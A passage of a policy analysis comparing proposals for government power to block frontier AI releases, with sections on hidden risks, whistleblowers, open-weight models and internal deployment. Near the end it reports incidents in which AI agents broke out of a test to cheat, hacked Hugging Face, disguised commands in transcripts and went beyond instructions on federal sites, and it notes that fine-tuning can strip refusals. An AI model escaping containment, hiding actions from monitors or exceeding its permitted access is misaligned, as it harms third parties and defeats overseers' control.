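The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the failure, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. This wording is narrower than that of Amodei's essay because it refers to the risk from models "as deployed" and to bans on "further" models. On a strict reading, the agency could more easily stop the developer's next release than the release of the dangerous model itself.

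Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could allow it to act only on the listed failures, not on its own assessment of a risk. They could also require it to ask a court for every remedy. The first restriction would leave the crucial judgement to an evaluator, and Anthropic recognises that developers may shop around for a lenient one. It suggests that government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, at least in high-stakes cases.

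Anthropic later drafted a bill that would make it harder for the government to block a release. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a licence. In June, going to court had been one of several options, and a "significant" risk had been enough. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a clause overriding state laws. Its interest in court approval is understandable, since it had lost its best public model because of a letter that no judge had reviewed.

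### The FRONTIER Act

The House bill divides developers by size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The strictest duties begin at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

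Companies in the top group must hire an independent verification organisation, a private firm that the Commerce Department licenses. The firm assesses the company's safety work continuously and can see unredacted records at any time. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

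Under the unusual standard these firms apply, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, a model with $20 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 10% chance of a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss would be $10 billion. The disaster could also harm people other than those who benefit from the model.

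The Secretary may suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that only the developer's staff use. An order can be limited to certain users, certain uses, or versions without a particular safeguard. The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days, and must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings. Every order must include the conditions for ending it.

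The bill therefore sets out a short escalation sequence, but the Secretary can skip the opportunity to fix the problem, and the bill doesn't say how long that opportunity must last. The bill also leaves unclear how close a disaster must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Government lawyers could argue that any model carrying such a risk today qualifies. A developer would reply that "imminent" has to mean a disaster is about to happen.

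Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising so far. He likes that it leaves technical standards to the verifiers, who can update them, instead of fixing them in law. The bill is less flexible about its computing threshold, which officials may raise but not lower. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could require fewer than 10^26 operations and fall outside the law. Anthropic's framework starts at 10^25 operations and suggests eventually adding a threshold based on capability.

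The specialists would also have little power over the final decision. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would write the rules and license the verifiers, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official and could issue an order without the official's agreement. The bill provides for the appointment in its list of definitions, a weakness that the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes.

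The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. OpenAI supports overriding such laws once a full federal system exists. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026) also argues that a federal law must replace the patchwork of state laws. By contrast, a coalition of advocacy groups asked senators in September for binding federal standards that states could exceed, in a letter that ARI (2026) published.

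### Third Way's plan and federal examiners

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes that the government require a review before launch and bar any model that fails it from sale. Sexton points out that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Great American AI Act draft requires anyone to decide before a launch whether to block the model. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could conduct the review. In both cases, he would raise CAISI's budget to at least $100 million a year, as the original Great American AI Act draft did.

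Sexton notes that government agencies can be slow, citing a sunscreen ingredient that American regulators approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia had begun using it. He thinks private verifiers might be faster, but developers would pay them, and they would have a harder time getting access to classified evidence. He wants a time limit on decisions to block a model, but does not say what the limit should be or how appeals would work.

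*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November, would place federal examiners inside the leading companies, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. They would have full access to models and facilities and would review safeguards during development, which would reveal dangers long before launch. Agencies would have six months to publish the hazard levels that examiners apply. The examiners would "identify and address" risks, but the framework doesn't explicitly let them stop a release. It is clearer about liability for military AI, where companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties for the resulting harm.

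The table compares the four proposals that say most about a release.

| Point | OpenAI blueprint | Anthropic framework, June | FRONTIER Act | Third Way plan (Sexton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most capable | Over 10^25 operations, if the company earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research | Over 10^26 operations; outside verification only for the largest companies | Frontier models, by training and capability |
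| Who tests | CAISI | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The developer, then a licensed private verifier | CAISI or licensed private verifiers |
| What lets government block | Nothing | A missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant remaining risk | The Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | The model fails its review |
| Burden of proof | None, because the developer decides | On the agency, if it has to sue | On the Secretary, at a hearing | In effect, on the developer |
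| Deadlines | The law sets one for CAISI; if CAISI misses it, the launch can go ahead | None for a decision to block | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | A time limit, but no figure |
| Appeal | Not needed | Fast court review | A hearing, then federal court | Not specified |
| Penalties | Enforceable, but no amounts | Fines that grow with worldwide revenue | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order; up to ten years in prison if deliberate | Not specified |

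### One biological risk under three proposals

Suppose Kestrel's developer plans to launch it publicly on day 30. On day 12, CAISI reports that Kestrel can guide a trained biologist through the hardest step in making a dangerous virus, and that Kestrel's filter failed to block this help in 3 of 20 attempts. The developer replies that it checks customers' identities and that its monitoring would catch anyone who tried to get this help.

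If the developer and CAISI disagree, OpenAI's blueprint lets the developer decide. The developer publishes CAISI's finding with its own reply and launches on day thirty. If CAISI is still testing when its deadline passes, the developer can launch without a finding.

The FRONTIER Act favours the government if the Commerce Secretary wants to act. The bill does not require the Secretary to issue an order, and without one Kestrel launches on time. Suppose the Secretary accepts CAISI's finding, gives the developer five days to fix the filter and issues a provisional order on day 17, which takes effect at once. If the developer asks for a hearing that day, the Secretary must rule by day 47, and the order lapses a week later unless a final one replaces it. The government can therefore keep Kestrel off the market until day 54 without convincing anyone outside the Commerce Department, because the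 Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses runs the hearing. The developer can ask a federal court to review the evidence only after a final order. The court must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for ruling.

The result under Anthropic's June framework depends on which options Congress picks. If the agency can't act on its own view of a risk, CAISI's finding counts only if the law treats CAISI as an independent evaluator, or if another evaluator agrees. If the agency must also go to court, Kestrel probably launches on day thirty unless a judge grants a temporary order first. The government might still win later, but the framework doesn't specify how quickly. Anthropic's October draft would make blocking the release harder, because the government would have to show the court that a catastrophe was imminent while the developer pointed to its monitoring.

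Third Way's plan would produce the quickest result because a model that failed CAISI's review would stay off the market. But the plan includes no stated way for the developer to prove that CAISI was wrong.

### Are AI models like aircraft?

Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it and can ground the aircraft later. He also mentions cars and drugs. The aviation comparison supports one important part of his argument, because Americans accept that a company can't put passengers in a new airliner just because it promises the plane is safe, and aviation has remained a large and inventive industry.

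The FAA has a much clearer standard. Engineers must show that a failure that would destroy a large airliner is extremely improbable, which in practice means a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour. They can estimate this because they know how often parts fail. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for a jailbreak, because attackers look for the weakest part of a filter and may tell others where it is.

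Aircraft also change slowly, and their makers need approval for major changes. A developer may alter an AI model or its safeguards within days, so an approval can quickly go out of date.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that even a mature certification system can fail. The plane's software could push its nose down when a faulty sensor reading indicated that it was about to stall. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing had stated in its safety analysis that the software could move the tail by 0.6 degrees, while the final version could move it by 2.5. In 2020 a House committee found that some of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA had conflicts of interest, and that FAA managers had at times overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

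The FAA also had a warning. After the first crash, in October 2018, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair. The agency alerted pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months later. The FAA had the power to ground the plane all along, but it did so only after the second crash, two days after China did.

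These failures are evidence against different parts of the AI proposals. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would do its own tests, which avoids the conflict of interest inside Boeing, but the developer would then decide whether its model was safe enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifiers wouldn't be the developer's employees, but the developer would choose and pay them. A careless verifier could lose its licence, but the bill protects it from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victims prove willful misconduct. Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund rather than having each developer pay its own.

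After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress tightened the FAA's control over company employees who certify aircraft. The December 2020 law didn't end the practice, because the FAA can't employ enough engineers to replace them, so the case doesn't show that regulators must do every test themselves. CAISI is far smaller than the FAA and would probably have to rely on outside testers too.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

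Officials who can block a product can also use that power to punish a company they dislike. The best evidence that this could happen with AI is the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).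 The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The designation concerned defence contracts, not the release of a model, and the government won in the higher court. The case shows that courts may accept a broad claim about national security, but it doesn't prove that officials would misuse a power to block releases. Other developers' terms for military use might differ from Anthropic's, but the argument that succeeded against Anthropic could apply to most of its rivals, because every developer that runs and updates its own models can influence them.

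The Fable 5 order came a few months after this quarrel began. Sexton asks whether officials would have acted the same way after a similar call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers comparable to Fable. Officials said Fable was more capable, but they published no standard that outsiders could use to check this. In August, ARI wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

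### Protections against political misuse

The proposals contain several protections that would have changed the events of June.

| Protection | Proposed in | Effect in a case like Fable 5 | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons and conditions for ending the order | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic would have known which repair would be enough | The Secretary must publish only final orders, not provisional ones |
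| No other legal route for blocking a model over imminent catastrophic risk | FRONTIER Act | Officials could not have used export controls to deal with such a risk | Orders that officials justify in another way, such as the risk of foreign spying |
| Action only after an evaluation fails or finds a serious risk | Anthropic framework | Amazon's report alone would not have justified a shutdown | A real danger that the evaluator overlooked |
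| The same standard for equally capable models | Anthropic framework | Officials would have had to justify leaving similar models on sale | Disputes over which models are equal |

The second protection is the most ambitious. It would bind the President as well as the agencies, and a developer could sue over any order that broke the rule. It would be less useful against informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6.

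The bill's time limits leave another gap, because courts generally can't review a provisional order until a final one exists. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire, no judge ever examines the evidence. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, well within the 45-day limit. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of the order and its preliminary basis within three days, which is much more than happened in June. But Congress couldn't lift the order quickly.

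An exception covers claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It might not cover a company's claim that an otherwise lawful order punished it for its speech, as Anthropic argued against the Pentagon. Congress could close this gap by letting a judge review any order that lasts more than a few days. That would slow the government only when its evidence was too weak to persuade a judge.

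Legal protections cannot force officials to block a company they favour. Sexton also worries that politicised decisions could let more dangerous models onto the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary could decline to act on a verifier's warning about a company they favour. Anthropic's equal treatment rule addresses favouritism directly, but a rival or a victim would need a way to enforce it.

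### The case for giving nobody this power

Opponents of a blocking power think these protections would fail when they mattered most. Officials who want to punish a company can usually find a technical reason to do so, and a company that depends on their approval may not dare to complain. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that regulators often lack the knowledge they need. Amodei repeats that warning in his essay but concludes that the dangers of AI now justify the risk. OpenAI's blueprint offers opponents a practical alternative, in which government finds and publicises dangers but never decides whether a model is released.

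This argument is weaker because government has intervened even without a specific law. Officials stopped Fable 5 with export controls and delayed GPT-5.6 by asking. If Congress does nothing, officials will keep these improvised methods and companies will get none of the protections in the proposals. A consistent opponent would therefore also want Congress to take away the existing powers, by adopting something like the FRONTIER Act's ban on other legal routes but not its emergency orders.

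That choice has a drawback in the biological case. If CAISI were right about Kestrel and the developer refused to wait, officials could not stop the launch. Vaccines and better screening of people who order DNA would reduce the danger, and both Anthropic and OpenAI want more investment in such defences. But Anthropic's framework says the most important of them take years to build.

Government could still influence developers as a customer. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies refuse to use any frontier model that hasn't gone through a recognised safety evaluation. A developer could then launch an untested model but would lose federal business. This power is milder than blocking a release, but it is also open to political misuse, since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the terms of a government contract.

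## Risks that nobody flags and models that cannot be recalled

The power to block a release helps only if officials learn of the danger while the developer still controls the model. But the developer may miss the risk, hide it, or have already published the model's weights. The model may also cause harm inside the company long before launch.

OpenAI missed a risk in July 2026. On July 16 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers, announced that an unknown intruder had got into its systems, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face*. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible and had broken out of a test to cheat on it, according to Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) notes that OpenAI recognised the intruders as its models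 only after Hugging Face went public.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the breach, agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. A company with a launch date has reasons not to look too closely at such signs, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it missed a risk or hid it. The report doesn't prove that OpenAI concealed anything.

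### When hiding a risk pays

Suppose Kestrel's developer finds the hospital jailbreak and expects that flagging it would delay the launch at a cost of $200 million. If it keeps quiet, it risks a fine. Let *D* be the cost of the delay, *F* the fine and *p* the chance that someone finds out. Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

*p* × *F* > *D*

A $1 million fine can never satisfy this condition, because the developer would lose only $1 million even if detection were certain. A $1.5 billion fine satisfies it once the chance of detection exceeds about 13% (200 divided by 1,500). If detection also forces the developer to accept the delay, the threshold for the large fine falls to about 12%, and the small fine deters only if the chance of detection is at least 99.5%.

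The table applies the simpler formula to actual penalties.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed to deter hiding |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No chance is high enough |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 13% if turnover is $50 billion; no chance is high enough below about $6.7 billion |
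| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | $1 million per violation per day for most breaches | About 55% if one violation lasts a year |

PolicyRisk's figure for the FRONTIER Act assumes that each day of silence counts as a new breach. The European fine is the only one in force that could exceed the cost of a $200 million delay, and only for a very large company.

An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the original New York fines would not have changed the developer's choice here.

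The developer might not owe a state fine. Kestrel's jailbreak isn't a reportable incident under either law, so a prosecutor would have to show that the developer broke its own framework, left required results out of its transparency report, or made a misleading statement.

The formula leaves out lost customers and lawsuits, which may deter a company more than a fine. It also doesn't cover a developer that honestly missed the danger. Companies could avoid bad news by testing less, so the law would need a separate fine for skipping required tests.

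Making it cheaper to flag a risk works as well as raising the fine. If officials responded to the Kestrel flag with a narrow restriction that cost $20 million, the $1.5 billion fine would deter the company from hiding the risk even if the chance of detection were only 1.3%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a related safe harbour for companies that discover a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it. They could receive a smaller penalty or none, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. This makes disclosure cheaper, though it doesn't reduce the cost of the delay.

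Several checks can reach 13% together even if none does alone. If three independent checks each had a 5% chance of exposing the jailbreak, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one would expose it.

### Whistleblowers

Employees are the most likely to know about a hidden test result. Under the bill the California Legislature passed, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

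The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who discovered the Kestrel jailbreak by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. An outside contractor hired to attack the model would also lack the new protection, because lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that broader coverage may improve accountability but might require developers to add reporting channels. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

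Legal protection may not be enough to persuade people to speak up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers it studied suffered retaliation, and that fear of it discouraged them in over 40% of cases. The paper argues for paying whistleblowers rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, already pays them 10–30% of the fines they help bring about, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

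Whistleblower rewards set as a percentage of the fine depend on large fines. At 10 to 30 percent, California's maximum fine of $1 million would yield $100,000 to $300,000, which is little compensation for losing a career in a small industry. A $1.5 billion fine would yield at least $150 million. According to the study of 30 cases, very generous rewards could also give companies an argument for resisting audits.

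### Audits, surprise tests and lawsuits

An auditor can check whether a company's records match its promises, but Kestrel's developer could keep the jailbreak out of the records. To find it, the auditor would need the raw test logs and the right to question the testers in private. Of the three states, only Illinois will require yearly audits, starting in 2028.

Unannounced tests are harder to prepare for. Once a model is on sale, officials can open an ordinary account and try to jailbreak it, so the developer can't tighten its filter beforehand. But officials could test an unreleased model only by entering the company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives member states a right to short-notice inspections of any facility in another member state. The inspected state can't refuse, but no state has ever used the right.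 AI research would also be harder to find than a chemical plant, since only its data centres and chips leave much physical trace.

Lawsuits make it more expensive for a developer to hide a risk. Suppose that hiding the jailbreak creates a 5% chance of $10 billion in damage. A developer that had to pay for all of it would face an expected bill of $500 million, so it would do better to flag the risk. If it expected to pay only a tenth, the expected bill would be $50 million and it would still do better to stay silent. Victims would also have to trace the attack to Kestrel, which is difficult if the hackers leave no record of the tool they used. The amended New York law, in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives private citizens no right to sue over violations and lets developers argue that someone else caused the harm.

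### What has brought risks to light

In 2025 and 2026, no whistleblower or lawsuit appears to have publicly exposed a catastrophic danger that a frontier developer was hiding. The *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns comes closest, but it was published after the Hugging Face breach.

Outside researchers have done better. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the breach with OpenAI's cooperation. According to Hochberg, they found that the agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI published its own report the same day, though Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that the company had still left some matters undisclosed.

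In September, the evaluation company Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer, but it had not reported any attempt to hack the site. OpenAI had not confirmed Transluce's claim, and the department said it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

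Developers have also disclosed incidents themselves, sometimes late. During a security test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, almost four weeks after it began selling the model (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

These cases are probably a small part of the total. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a late September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of security incidents and that the problem was far more complex than the public knew. Many of the incidents may be trivial, but outsiders can't check.

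Most known incidents came to light because an agent had accessed someone else's computers. Kestrel's jailbreak would leave no such trace until a criminal used it. Reports from rivals could help, as Amazon's did with Fable 5, but rivals can test only the models they can access. Hochberg wants developers to report to an independent body on incidents, the fixes they applied and independent checks of those fixes, because he thinks only the developer has the evidence needed to judge whether a fix worked.

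### Why open weights need a decision before release

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers concentrate on protections that take effect before release or last after it, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models, produced the framework together.

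Few safeguards last once people can run their own copy of a model. They can leave out the filter. The model's trained refusals are part of its weights, but a small amount of further training can undo them, sometimes by accident when a user trains the model on harmless material. Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but researchers have reversed the effects of some of the best methods with as few as ten unrelated training examples. Only one person needs the skill to do this, because they can publish the altered copy for everyone else.

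Fixes to an openly released model don't spread as reliably as the model itself. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Alibaba could publish a corrected model but couldn't make any of those developers adopt it.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a longer-lasting defence, because a user can't switch on an ability the model never had. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences available, but warn that a user can still give the model the missing information later. They say developers should attack their own models before release by stripping the safeguards and training the model for misuse, then judge the result by a stricter standard than they would apply to a closed model.

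If Kestrel's developer planned to publish its weights, the new filter would be irrelevant, even if it had withstood 200 hours of attacks. The risk would depend on what Kestrel can do without a filter, and the developer already knows that Kestrel can take over hospital software. The developer could delay publication until the hospitals had installed the repair that the software's maker expects on day 45. But Kestrel might find the next flaw just as easily, so reviewers would have to test its hacking ability in general.

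### Should open models face the same review?

The federal framework of August 2026 apparently exempts open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks this makes no sense. Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and he asks why that should exempt the model from tests that a closed model like its predecessor would face. He thinks developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights.

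One objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because attackers will remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. That reply understates the difference, since the developer of a closed model can shut down the account of someone who does this. A better reply is that reviewers can test the open model with its safeguards removed, since that is the version attackers would use.

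Another objection is that a ban would be unenforceable once copies had spread around the world. MacCarthy answers that most people get open models through hosting sites such as Hugging Face or rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and American law can reach all of these companies. Enforcing a ban through them would keep the model away from most businesses and casual users. But it would do much less against a foreign intelligence service or a capable criminal group, which needs only one copy, so a ban is a poor substitute for reviewing the model before release.

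The AI Frontiers essay argues against precaution. It says governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that they can't reduce in a less burdensome way. Otherwise, everyone would have to rent the best AI from a few large companies. Open models let researchers look for hidden faults and let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines. They can also help defenders. Outlook Business reports that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model during the July attack because American tools refused to help.

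Part of this case is now out of date. In August 2025 the essay could say that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Eight months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was finding flaws in every major operating system. Releasing an open model with the same abilities would need a much stronger justification than releasing the models the essay was written about.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The essay accepts that government could require outside evaluations before release and make developers share the findings with bodies such as CAISI and document the reasons for their decision. The two sides disagree about what should happen to a model that does badly, which MacCarthy would ban.

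Tse and colleagues would match the scrutiny of an open model to the risk it adds, so a review doesn't have to burden every one. A model that exceeds the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well behind them would need only a simple evaluation. They also warn that many small increases in risk can add up, even if each release looks acceptable alone.

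### What to ask of foreign developers

American officials can't inspect a laboratory in Beijing, but some Chinese developers already accept parts of what a regulator might ask. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI cited the risk of misuse when it released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A framework that Z.AI helped write would suspend any release that crossed certain "red lines", such as one for biological weapons. Because the account of the release also comes from Z.AI, this evidence shows what the company is willing to promise but doesn't establish how strictly it tests.

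A government could therefore ask foreign developers, like domestic ones, for outside tests of the stripped model, a staged release and published results. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States. A company that wants American customers would have a reason to comply, but one that gives its model away may care less. Barring its model from the country would also deprive American defenders of it while attackers abroad kept it.

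Agreements between governments could reach further. Condon reports that President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A warning about a specific open model, sent before its release, would be a useful early test of the agreement.

### Danger before release

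*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the most advanced AI systems would first be used inside the companies that build them. A rule that applies only at release therefore misses the period when the newest model is least familiar. According to Axios, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so such a rule would not have applied to it.

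Companies also take risks with internal models that they would not take with customers. OpenAI ran the July test without its usual filters to measure the models' full hacking ability. Hochberg reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board inside the company and about 700 joined the attack. Kwon and Casper add that an internal model may be able to read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. If it helps build the next model, its faults could affect a product that customers won't see for months.

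California and New York cover some of this, and Illinois copies California's rules. The table draws mainly on Kwon and Casper's comparison.

| Law | Does it cover internal use? | What officials may still not learn |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes; large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments | The test data behind the summaries, and what counts as using a model "extensively" |
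| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027, on similar terms | The same, and which internal models exist, since only developers have to register |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Details of a model before it goes on the market, when the full report is due |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a 2025 federal bill) | Officials could demand code and weights, but could enforce the rules only after external release | Which companies to ask |

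Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for those built solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question and gives arguments on both sides.

The American state laws give officials information but no power to intervene. California's lawmakers also dropped an earlier requirement to publish internal risk assessments, so only a few state employees will read the summaries. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

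Regulators in other industries start earlier. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. AI is harder to supervise this way because an internal model may change every week, and a full review of each change would halt research. A rule could instead require a new assessment when the developer gives a model a dangerous permission, such as access to the internet, the company's live systems or the controls for training other models. Kestrel's engineers might have used the model for two months before anyone tested it on hospital software, but under such a rule they would have had to run that test before connecting the model to the internet.

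For now, the developer decides when an internal danger is serious enough to stop work. OpenAI paused training after the July attack and strengthened its security. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test environment again in September, and that it paused a second time. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, but its confidence in July had been mistaken.
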